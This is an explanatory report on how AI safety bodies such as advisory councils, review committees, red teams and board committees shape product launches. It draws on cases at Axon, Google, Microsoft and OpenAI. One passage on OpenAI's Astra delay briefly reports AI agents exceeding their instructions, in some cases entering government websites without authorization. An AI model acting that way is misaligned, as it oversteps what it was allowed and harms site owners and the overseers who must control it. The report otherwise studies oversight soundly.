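# How safety advisory bodies influence launch decisions at AI companies

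## The kinds of safety body and where they enter a launch decision

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products usually ask someone to judge whether a product is safe before releasing it. A safety body is any group, inside or outside a company, that has this task. It may consist of outside academics, employees, people hired to attack the product, or a few members of the board of directors. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, have each set up at least one. Some warnings from these bodies have stopped a product, while others reached executives who launched anyway. In some cases the company never asked for the body's opinion. How much a warning influences a launch depends largely on when it arrives and whether anyone has to respond to it.

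### The course of a release

Practice varies by company, but a release generally goes through design, training, testing, review, a decision, a staged rollout and monitoring. The stages overlap, and a small update may skip several of them.

At the design stage, the product is only a plan and is easy to change. A safety body can still ask who will use it, or whether the company should build it at all. Outside advisers have the most scope to influence the product at this stage, provided the company consults them in time. Employee reviewers can also start this early. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company conducted more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", its category for certain high-impact cases, between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of them concerned agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

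Next the company trains the model, the underlying system on which the product runs. Safety rules can apply before training ends. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that trigger required safeguards. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, regardless of release plans. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical rule to Astra, a model still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not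 rule out that Astra had Critical ability. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Employees often use a model before any customer does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats this internal use as a separate stage and recommends a dedicated board to approve it and decide who gets access and for what purpose. A safety body that first reviews a model just before public launch is too late to address the risks of earlier internal use.

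Red teams and outside testers take part at the testing stage. A red team attacks or probes a system before release to find its failures, while an outside tester is an independent organisation with access to the model. Microsoft reports that its red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. Over the past year the company also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risk, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological weapons. OpenAI divides its own testing into automated evaluations, which every covered model undergoes, and "deep dives", which are slower work such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. Testers can show that a safeguard fails, but they do not normally decide what the company does about it.

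At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of senior employees from different parts of the company. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI expects the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which favours altering a launch over stopping it.

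*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term *deployment decision protocols* for the rules on whether, how and under what conditions a system is released. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person they designate makes that decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which links model capabilities to safeguards, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose directors. The risk report needs the approval of the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers already create.

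A company's written rules at this stage can be strong in some areas but missing in others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 90% on having a management-level risk committee and 75% on its rules for go/no-go decisions, but zero on assigning each risk to a named owner.

A company can also approve a limited launch. It can release a smaller model first and hold back the larger one, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2. It can also keep the model on its own servers, where it can check who customers are and cut off their access. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a safety body could write the strategy for such releases as well as examine individual models. The company makes a new decision each time it widens access, so a safety body whose advice was rejected at one stage may get another chance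 to influence the release at the next.

Monitoring begins once people use the product, and for some risks it is the main check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, argues that monitoring after release may handle harmful manipulation better than tests before release. If so, a committee that meets before launch will have little evidence on manipulation, and its approval should carry less weight on that subject.

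### Who appoints them, and who must answer

An advisory council is a panel of outside experts who give advice but have no power over the launch decision. A review committee is a group of employees who must examine a product before it launches. A board committee is a group of directors who oversee management and may have legal power over releases. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of body, but individual charters depart from it.

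| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | When | Who must answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | The company's managers or directors | Whatever the company chooses to show | At scheduled meetings, or when the company asks | Nobody, unless its charter names someone |
| Review committee | Senior managers | Internal test results and planned safeguards | Before each launch that the rules cover | The product team, and the executive who decides |
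| Red team | Managers in safety or security | The working system | During testing, sometimes again after launch | The team that builds the product |
| Outside tester | The company, by agreement with an independent organisation | The model, within agreed limits of access and time | Mostly late in testing | The company, as far as the agreement requires |
| Board committee | The board of directors | Briefings and reports from management | Around major releases | The chief executive and other managers |

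What each body sees matters as much as who appoints it. An advisory council cannot ask for a test result if it does not know that the test took place. Infrequent meetings are also a handicap. Google's short-lived external council of 2019 planned to meet four times a year, according to Schuett and colleagues. A launch date can change several times between two such meetings.

Employees on a review committee know the company and have access to its documents, but they work for the people whose plans they judge. Schuett and colleagues point out that management can disband an internal body at will, and that its members have less protection when they argue for something unwelcome. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the SAG for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership can also make decisions without the participation of the SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

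Outside testers depend on the company for access. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers, who assess the company's written risk report and need not test the model. Anthropic commits to sending them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report by then. The reviewers can embarrass the company and influence its next decision, but this timetable gives them little opportunity to affect the current one.

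Directors have the strongest legal position, since management answers to them, but they are also the furthest from the evidence. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for example, can delay a release. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, though the committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams.

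A veto is the power to stop a launch without anyone else's agreement. A binding warning is weaker, because the company can still launch if it either acts on the warning or formally and accountably overrides it. Schuett and colleagues think a company can make an external body's decisions binding by contract, although at worst it would be legally liable for breach if it ignored them. They think it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal body's decisions legally binding. In 2023 they knew of one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content, not product launches.

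### Five ways a warning can end

A safety body can have a launch blocked, delayed or changed. If it is blocked, the company gives up the planned launch. If it is delayed, the product comes out later than it otherwise would have. If it is changed, the product has different features, stronger safeguards or a narrower group of users.

In the remaining outcomes, the safety body fails to influence the launch. Decision-makers overrule a warning when they receive it and launch as planned. They bypass a body when they decide without showing it the product, or before it has finished its work. When a warning is overruled, at least someone knew of the danger and accepted it, whereas after a bypass an executive can truthfully say that nobody had objected.

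These outcomes can combine. Companies often delay a launch to make a change, and a long delay may become a block without anyone announcing it. Safety bodies can also get different results from the same launch, for instance when a company adopts the red team's fixes but ignores the advisory council's view that the product should not exist. These categories do not cover approval without a warning, which may well be how most reviews end.

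### The same warning from two bodies

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers questions about prescription medicines and plans to launch it on 1 June. In 200 test conversations about children's doses, the chatbot gives a dangerous answer three times, a rate of 1.5%. The company expects 10,000 such conversations a day, which at that rate would produce about 150 dangerous answers. A safety body recommends leaving children's medicines out of the product until the rate falls.

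In one version, the body is an advisory council. Its eight members learn of the problem from slides at their April meeting and send a memo to the head of product. No rule requires her to reply or to pass the memo to the chief executive. She thinks a warning label is enough, so she overrules the council, and the chatbot launches with the label on 1 June. The members can resign or, if their contracts allow, publish the memo, but parents are already using the product.

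In the other version, the same memo comes from a review committee whose sign-off the company's rules require. The head of product disagrees just as much, but if she does nothing, the chatbot stays unreleased past 1 June. She can fix the errors and launch in August, launch on time for adult medicines only, or ask the chief executive to override the committee in writing, with reasons and a signature. Because the chief executive can override it, the committee's warning is binding but is not a veto.

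The evidence and people's opinions are the same in both versions. If nobody acts, the product launches despite the council's objection, whereas an objection from the committee holds it back. Overriding the committee in writing also carries a personal risk for the chief executive, whose name will be on the override if a child comes to harm.

Sign-off power has limits. The committee's members may owe their jobs to the chief executive and might accept the warning label to keep the June date, whereas the council's members have careers elsewhere and can be blunt with less risk. The sign-off requirement also protects very little if the rules let the chief executive launch without consulting the committee.

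### Why influence is hard to measure

Outsiders rarely learn which of these outcomes occurred. In an interview reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chairs the SSC, declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Some secrecy is reasonable, since such a body discusses unreleased models and unfixed weaknesses. But outsiders can't tell from his answer whether the committee has stopped several models or never objected to anything. Even a plain "never" would not have shown that the committee had no influence, because staff who expect an objection may fix the problem before the committee meets.

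The interview came just after OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that gave Kolter's oversight a formal place in the company's new structure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that some of the commitments could matter a great deal or could "just be the words on paper". He thought it was too early to tell.

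The cases that do become public are a skewed sample. People who resign in protest or leak documents have usually lost an argument, and those who won one have little reason to talk to reporters. Schuett and colleagues give dates and numbers for the collapse of Google's external council and the resignations from Axon's ethics board, but they spend only half a sentence on an apparent success, in which an internal committee at the AI laboratory DeepMind "played a key role" in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures.

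Smaller changes leave even less evidence. Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. This is good evidence that review is routine at the company, but nobody outside the company could work out how many of those products would have launched in the same form without it. Reviewers can also influence a product before any review begins, for example when a designer drops a risky feature because he expects them to reject it.

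Even a public delay may have several causes. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont does not attribute the decision to any committee. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. The announcement of the delay also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over misuse of its models. The researchers' concerns may have been enough to cause the delay, or they may have prevailed because a delay that week suited others too.

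To credit a safety body with a particular result, one would want a launch plan with a date, a written warning from before the decision, a visible change afterwards, and an account from someone who took part. Few public cases have all four. In announcements, companies tend to report the change but not who asked for it, and leaked warnings often come without the reasoning of the executives who received them.

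## Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone, 2018 to 2022

Axon sells equipment to police forces. Its best-known product is the Taser, a weapon that fires barbed probes and uses electricity to make a person's muscles contract. About 94% of US police agencies issue Tasers (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023, *Axon's Project ION*). Axon is also the largest US maker of body-worn cameras, and it runs Evidence.com, an online service that stores police footage and other digital evidence. In April 2018, while considering whether to add face recognition to its cameras, Axon launched an outside ethics board to advise on its AI products (Segarra, 2018, *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*).

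### What Axon promised the board

The ethics board was an advisory council whose task was to guide Axon and "not to formally approve particular products", according to the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon chose the first members in consultation with some of them, and existing members then suggested and ratified later ones. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and policing. Each could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Members signed non-disclosure agreements covering products still in development, but could speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public.

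Some of the people Axon most wanted on the board refused to join. On the day of the first meeting, more than 40 civil rights and technology groups published a letter to the board. They called real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical and asked the board to oppose any product whose misuse Axon could not effectively limit.

In a set of operating principles, Axon promised to let the board discuss the pros and cons of any new AI or police technology with substantial ethical risks while the company was still considering it. Axon also promised to talk to the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to explain what data its algorithms used and how people might misuse them. The principles did not require Axon to follow the board's advice or respond to it, and the members had to ask for a public response to their first report.

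The arrangement worked fairly well at first, though there were early problems. Axon's presentations took up so much of the first meetings that members had little time to talk, and on one occasion they learned of a product only shortly before they were due to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance and timing meetings to fit its development schedule. In 2019 the members said that Axon had never refused them information and had been "fastidious" about the principles.

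### Face recognition, 2019

The board spent more time on face recognition in its first year than on any other subject. Members considered three uses they expected to be less controversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local most-wanted list. Each proved more difficult than they expected. For instance, most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences, so a system built to find violent fugitives could come to be used on people with unpaid parking tickets.

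In June 2019 the Axon AI Ethics Board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The board said the technology would at least have to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products, which identify a person by comparing a face with a database. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, accepted, saying in a statement quoted by Complex that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

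The board's advice against face matching was its best-known success, but it was easy for Axon to follow. Axon had told the members that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product, although it was doing research and watching the field. The board therefore persuaded Axon to publicly give up an option, for a period that Smith left open, rather than blocking a planned launch.

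In another case, which may be better evidence of influence, Axon withdrew a new software tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected. The members who later resigned listed this among their achievements but described it in only a few words.

### The drone pilot and the vote

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about Project ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. The members considered it for more than a year and decided to judge only the use they found most persuasive, which was against an armed person. Officers often use a gun in that situation because a Taser reaches 25 feet at most. A drone could carry the Taser closer, which might save the person's life without endangering an officer.

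The board first designed the safest pilot programme it could, and then voted on whether Axon should run it. Under its design, a human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Local legislators would have to authorise the drones. Police would publish video of each use, and Axon could disable the drones of a customer who misused them.

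Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force. Only three studies address cause and effect, and Friedman and colleagues call the evidence mixed. In Chicago, overall use of force rose 10% after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns, though overall force declined after Axon changed its training materials. In a British study, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but the more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first. A Las Vegas study was more encouraging, but it took place during a training exercise where officers faced no danger.

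In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even assuming that Axon would adopt every safeguard. Both sides took the possible benefit seriously, because US police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the previous year. The four members who voted for the pilot thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities.

The eight members in the majority doubted that police would follow the rules. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and Axon could not vet the individual officers who would use the weapon. In Florida alone, almost 1,100 officers working in an average year had previously been fired by their own agency or another. This reasoning was close to the test that the civil rights groups had proposed in 2018. They also worried that competitors would follow Axon with armed drones that lacked its safeguards.

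According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members had been firm about the controls because they knew that Axon might run the pilot anyway. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff, and its director, Barry Friedman, chaired the board.

### From announcement to pause

Later that month a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote and before the board had explained its reasoning, Axon (2022) announced that it had "formally begun development" of a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. The drones would already be installed in schools, and a remote operator would use one to incapacitate an attacker in less than 60 seconds. Axon expected a working demonstration in 2023 and a full system in 2024.

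Axon disclosed the vote near the end of the press release, saying that most of the board had advised against proceeding and that it had asked the members to "re-engage" in light of the shootings. Smith told the Associated Press that he had gone public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the police, who had waited more than an hour to confront the Uvalde gunman (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*).

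Members learned of the plan shortly before the public did. Friedman recalled in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), "I begged Rick not to go public". The board had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use but had never evaluated it or designed safeguards for it. Many members also thought the plan impractical because mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser from working, and a drone cannot open a classroom door. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors. The plan also relied on networks of cameras in schools, although the board had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance.

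Axon overruled the board on arming drones and bypassed it on putting them in schools. The members considered this a breach of the company's promise to consult them. The operating principles covered technologies that Axon was merely considering, so they applied even though Axon had only announced a project and not launched a product. Axon did speak to the board before the announcement, but it told members about the decision at the last minute, which gave them little chance to discuss it.

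By Sunday 5 June, Wael Abd-Almageed had told Reuters that he and eight others on the 12-member board were resigning. Smith then announced that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback", according to the Reuters account carried by UAS Vision. The nine published their statement the next day. They wrote that they had always known their role was advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time the company had "charged ahead" in a way that struck many of them as trading on the shootings. They said they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". At least one of the nine had not opposed the pilot, since only eight members had, so the resignations were about more than the disagreement over armed drones.

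Smith said the announcement had been meant to "initiate a conversation", and that the response had given Axon a deeper appreciation of the issues. According to Balsamo, he called it unfortunate that members had left before Axon "had a chance to address their technical questions". In remarks published by Police Magazine, Smith said the school drone was "an idea, not a product" and the delivery date had only expressed what might be possible. That is hard to reconcile with his promise of "formal product development" in the press release. Friedman asked why Axon had needed to hurry if, on its own best timetable, it would have nothing ready for a couple of years.

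### What stopped the project

Axon knew the result of the vote and went ahead anyway, so the vote alone does not explain the reversal. That leaves the resignations and the public reaction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, credited both, thanking the members who had resigned and the people who had protested on social media (EFF 2022). Smith did not specify in his statement whose feedback changed his mind, and customers or directors may have objected in private.

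The timing suggests that the resignations triggered the pause. According to Friedman and colleagues, Axon kept promoting the drone in the days after the announcement and showed no sign of reconsidering, despite the criticism. Axon paused the project only after Reuters had learned that nine board members were leaving. Friedman and colleagues are describing the effect of their own resignations, so their account deserves some caution, but the Reuters report supports the order of events.

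The resignations would have put much less pressure on Axon had they stayed private. The vote probably helped too, because it let reporters write that Axon had gone against its own advisers, which made it harder for Smith to present the announcement as the start of an open discussion. Axon most likely paused because the resignations turned a rejected recommendation into a public embarrassment, and because pausing was easy when it had no finished drone to withdraw and no customers waiting for one.

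### What Axon did next

The board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, who advise on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. A year later The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports appeared to be gone too. Axon declined to make council members available for interviews and did not directly answer whether the council was advising on armed drones.

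Axon resumed work on the idea, or perhaps never fully stopped. By January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to build support for it. In April Axon said it saw long-term opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads", and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon abandon the Taser drone. Axon responded with an estimate that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. As of September 2023 Axon had no Taser drone for sale.

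Axon has since moved much further into drones. In November 2026 it agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and become its exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The partnership centres on drones that respond to emergency calls.

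Axon's ethics board could at most restrain Axon, and another company has meanwhile put a version of the school idea into practice. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that remote pilots can send out drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel at Deltona High School in Florida.

The commitment on face recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, reports that about 50 officers took part. The officers did not see the matches, which staff were to analyse later at the station. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch, and said the technology had become significantly more accurate.

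In 2019 the board had asked for equal performance across groups as well as accuracy from face recognition. Axon acknowledged in 2025 that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, so the demand for equal performance remained unmet. The members had planned to reconsider the technology if it met their conditions, but their board no longer existed by 2025.

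Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. The police said they did not need her approval at that stage, but she said they did, according to the CBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*.

Friedman told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea", but he wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and wanted local legislators to debate the technology before police used it. In his view, Axon had simply "found an agency willing to go ahead".

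## Internal review at Google and Microsoft before and after ChatGPT

Axon's ethics board advised the company for four years before most of its members resigned, but Google's outside council lasted only nine days in the spring of 2019 and never met. Google and Microsoft relied mainly on employees and executives to review their AI products, and by 2021 these reviewers had turned down some paying customers. Early in 2023, both companies released chatbots despite warnings from their own staff.

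### Google's outside council

Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. Its eight members included a philosopher, a former diplomat and several computer scientists. Google wanted their help applying its AI Principles, an ethical charter it had issued in June 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone imagery for the US Air Force. The council would review projects and plans and write reports on whether any broke the principles, but it would have no veto, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019). Walker said the reports "will help keep us honest".

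The council was to serve for the rest of the year. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, promised four meetings starting in April and a published summary of the discussions. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson recalled that members expected to spend the whole first meeting on a face recognition policy that Google had drafted internally and wanted them to "stress test". Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, wrote that Google had looked for people who would say exactly what they thought but also listen to each other. She added that nobody had ever meant the council to have executive control.

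Critics immediately objected to two of the members. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, which made her a tactless choice so soon after Maven, and Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove James because of what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views (Fortune, 2019). Nearly 2,500 employees signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* (2019). One member had already quit within days of the announcement, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*.

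On 4 April Google ended the council. In a note added to the original announcement, the company said ATEAC "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Bryson thought the public had lost something, including the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf critics had attacked the council. She had a point about timing, since the face recognition policy was still a proposal, but Google could have ignored the members' advice. The episode is better evidence about how to choose a council than about whether Google would have listened to one. Axon's board members helped choose their colleagues, whereas Bryson first learned who hers were from an email Google sent late in the process.

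### The committees inside

Google already had an internal process for applying its principles, which 9to5Google described as involving three groups. A responsible innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, handled daily work and first assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave technical advice. A council of senior executives took the hardest cases.

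Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* describes the steps of a review. Any team can ask for advice, and reviewers also look at a pipeline of research papers and product ideas. They weigh the likely benefits and harms, consult specialists in fields such as privacy, and apply precedents from earlier reviews. The reviewers decide whether Google should pursue the application, unless the decision might affect several products, in which case executives make it.

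The reviewers had the formal power to stop a product, but many products never reached them. Google said it had reviewed 100 projects by the end of 2018, and Business Insider reported that these did not include Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of products were still almost entirely voluntary. The main exceptions were research papers and the work of Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other businesses and reviewed both its products and its customer deals. Research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children also needed a review, according to the Bloomberg story, which Insurance Journal published as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

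Microsoft organised its review around the harm that a use of AI could cause. A "Sensitive Use" is one that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a working group that discusses these cases and recommends how to reduce the risk. The group can refer difficult cases to the Aether Committee, an internal body that advises Microsoft's senior leaders. Those leaders decide novel, high-impact cases.

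Both companies thus kept the biggest decisions for executives. This is easy to justify, because executives answer for the whole business and can weigh a product's benefits against its risks. But it also means that reviewers tend to have the least power over the company's most important products.

### What they turned down

In September 2021, Reuters described several refusals after interviewing the executives in charge of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM (published by Euronews as *Voice mimicry and mind control*, 2021). The most detailed case began in September 2020, when a financial firm asked Google Cloud to help it use AI to decide whom to lend money to.

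In October, an internal committee at Google voted unanimously against a Google Cloud project on AI credit scoring. The committee, known internally as "Lemonaid", was made up of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. They concluded that a lending system would have to learn from past decisions, and so might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. They rejected the project even though Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, wanted a foothold in it, and already had large banks as clients.

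After blocking one deal, the committee barred all deals related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem. Google Cloud lost at least one contract and stayed out of that market while the policy lasted. The committee told the sales team that the company still hoped to build credit products once research on unfair bias had advanced enough.

In 2020 Google's Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a company-wide panel of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, held back new features that infer people's emotions. Jen Gennai, who founded and led Google's Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters that the council worried about cultural differences in how faces express feelings. Google's loss is harder to estimate because it had not yet launched the features. In 2021 a second Cloud committee, "Iced Tea", began reviewing a service that had sorted photos of faces into joy,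 sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015. Reuters did not report that Google had withdrawn the service.

In Microsoft's best-documented case, the company released a product with restrictions. The software, later sold as Custom Neural Voice, could copy a person's voice from a short sample. It could restore speech to people who had lost it, but could also produce fake recordings of politicians. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel debated the product for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. In February 2021, the panel approved a full release on the condition that Microsoft verify the consent of anyone whose voice a customer copied. Employees trained in the company's AI policy also had to approve each purchase. The review delayed the release considerably, and the restrictions reduced the pool of customers.

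At a Stanford University conference in April 2019, Smith described another refusal. A California law enforcement agency had wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to check everyone they stopped against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and members of minorities more often, because it had trained the system mostly on pictures of white men. "We said this technology is not your answer," Smith recalled, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal (2019). He did not say which people or committee made the decision, and Microsoft did not disclose the agency's name or the value of the contract.

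At that point Microsoft was deciding customer by customer. It also refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated "not free", but supplied an American prison because it thought the limited setting made the technology acceptable. When he announced ATEAC, Walker said Google had chosen not to supply face recognition at all. Microsoft adopted a broader rule on 11 June 2020, when Smith said it would not sell the technology to US police until the country had a national law based on human rights. IBM and Amazon had announced their own limits earlier that week (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*), so Microsoft had less to lose to those two competitors by refusing.

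These accounts come mostly from people who ran the reviews or led the company, and who chose which cases to discuss. The lending case is still persuasive because it includes a date, a vote, a written policy and a plausible commercial loss. It shows that a committee of employees could stop a deal the business wanted. None of these cases shows a committee stopping a product the chief executive had made a priority.

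### Bard

In 2020 Google announced a chatbot called Meena but judged it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which soon had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December and began adding similar technology to the company's main products.

Walker met the executives on the ATRC and told them that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was pushing hard for releases. Gennai, who attended, described the meeting to her staff in a recording that The New York Times obtained. By her account, Walker told the group, "This is the company priority." He asked for their concerns, but also said, "Let's get in line." He wanted the council to fast-track AI projects, though some executives said they would maintain safety standards. Communications Today carries the newspaper's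 April 2023 story under the title *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

Gennai also told her team in December that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on readiness for release, and engineers still needed 100% in areas such as child safety. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she thought "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough.

Google announced Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, in February 2023. That month, an employee wrote in an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that the chatbot got simple facts wrong. Shortly before the launch, Google asked employees to test Bard. One reported that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or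 death.

In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they recommended blocking Bard's release. They thought it was not ready, even with the safeguards Google had added. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Gennai disputed this account. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms" to the document. She said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to recommend whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said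 it had limited the release because of the internal debates, and that responsible AI remained a top priority.

The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because Gennai could have added risks to the list while making them sound less serious, and she did not deny removing the recommendation. Neither news story establishes whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had wanted to block the launch. Either they knew and overruled the warning, or they approved the launch without important evidence because Gennai had overruled the warning before it reached them.

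The debates may also have changed the launch, as Google maintained. Google launched with guardrails and a limited audience, which probably reduced the number of people an early mistake could harm. But companies often release new products in stages for commercial reasons, so we can't credit the reviewers with these restrictions without knowing what Google had planned before it heard their objections.

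### Whether competition weakened review

The comparison between Meena and Bard is strong evidence that competition mattered. Google kept Meena from the public when no rival had a popular chatbot, but released Bard within four months of ChatGPT. Gennai's remarks on fairness scores and Walker's instructions to the ATRC also show how competitive pressure reached the reviewers. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that Google had instructed safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them.

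Bloomberg relied on 18 current and former workers and The New York Times on 15, and these sources may not have been typical of their colleagues. Some employees thought that Google had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. But both news organisations also saw internal documents, and the most damaging evidence about the ATRC meeting came from a recording of Gennai, who defended the launch.

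By Gennai's explanation, Google may have been applying different rules to an experiment rather than lowering its standards. A limited trial can reasonably be held to a lower standard than a finished product, since the company can watch for problems and withdraw it. Google's outline of its review process also gives executives the decision when several products are affected, and Google was about to put the same kind of technology into many of its products. On that reading, the executives were entitled to decide on Bard whatever the reviewers recommended.

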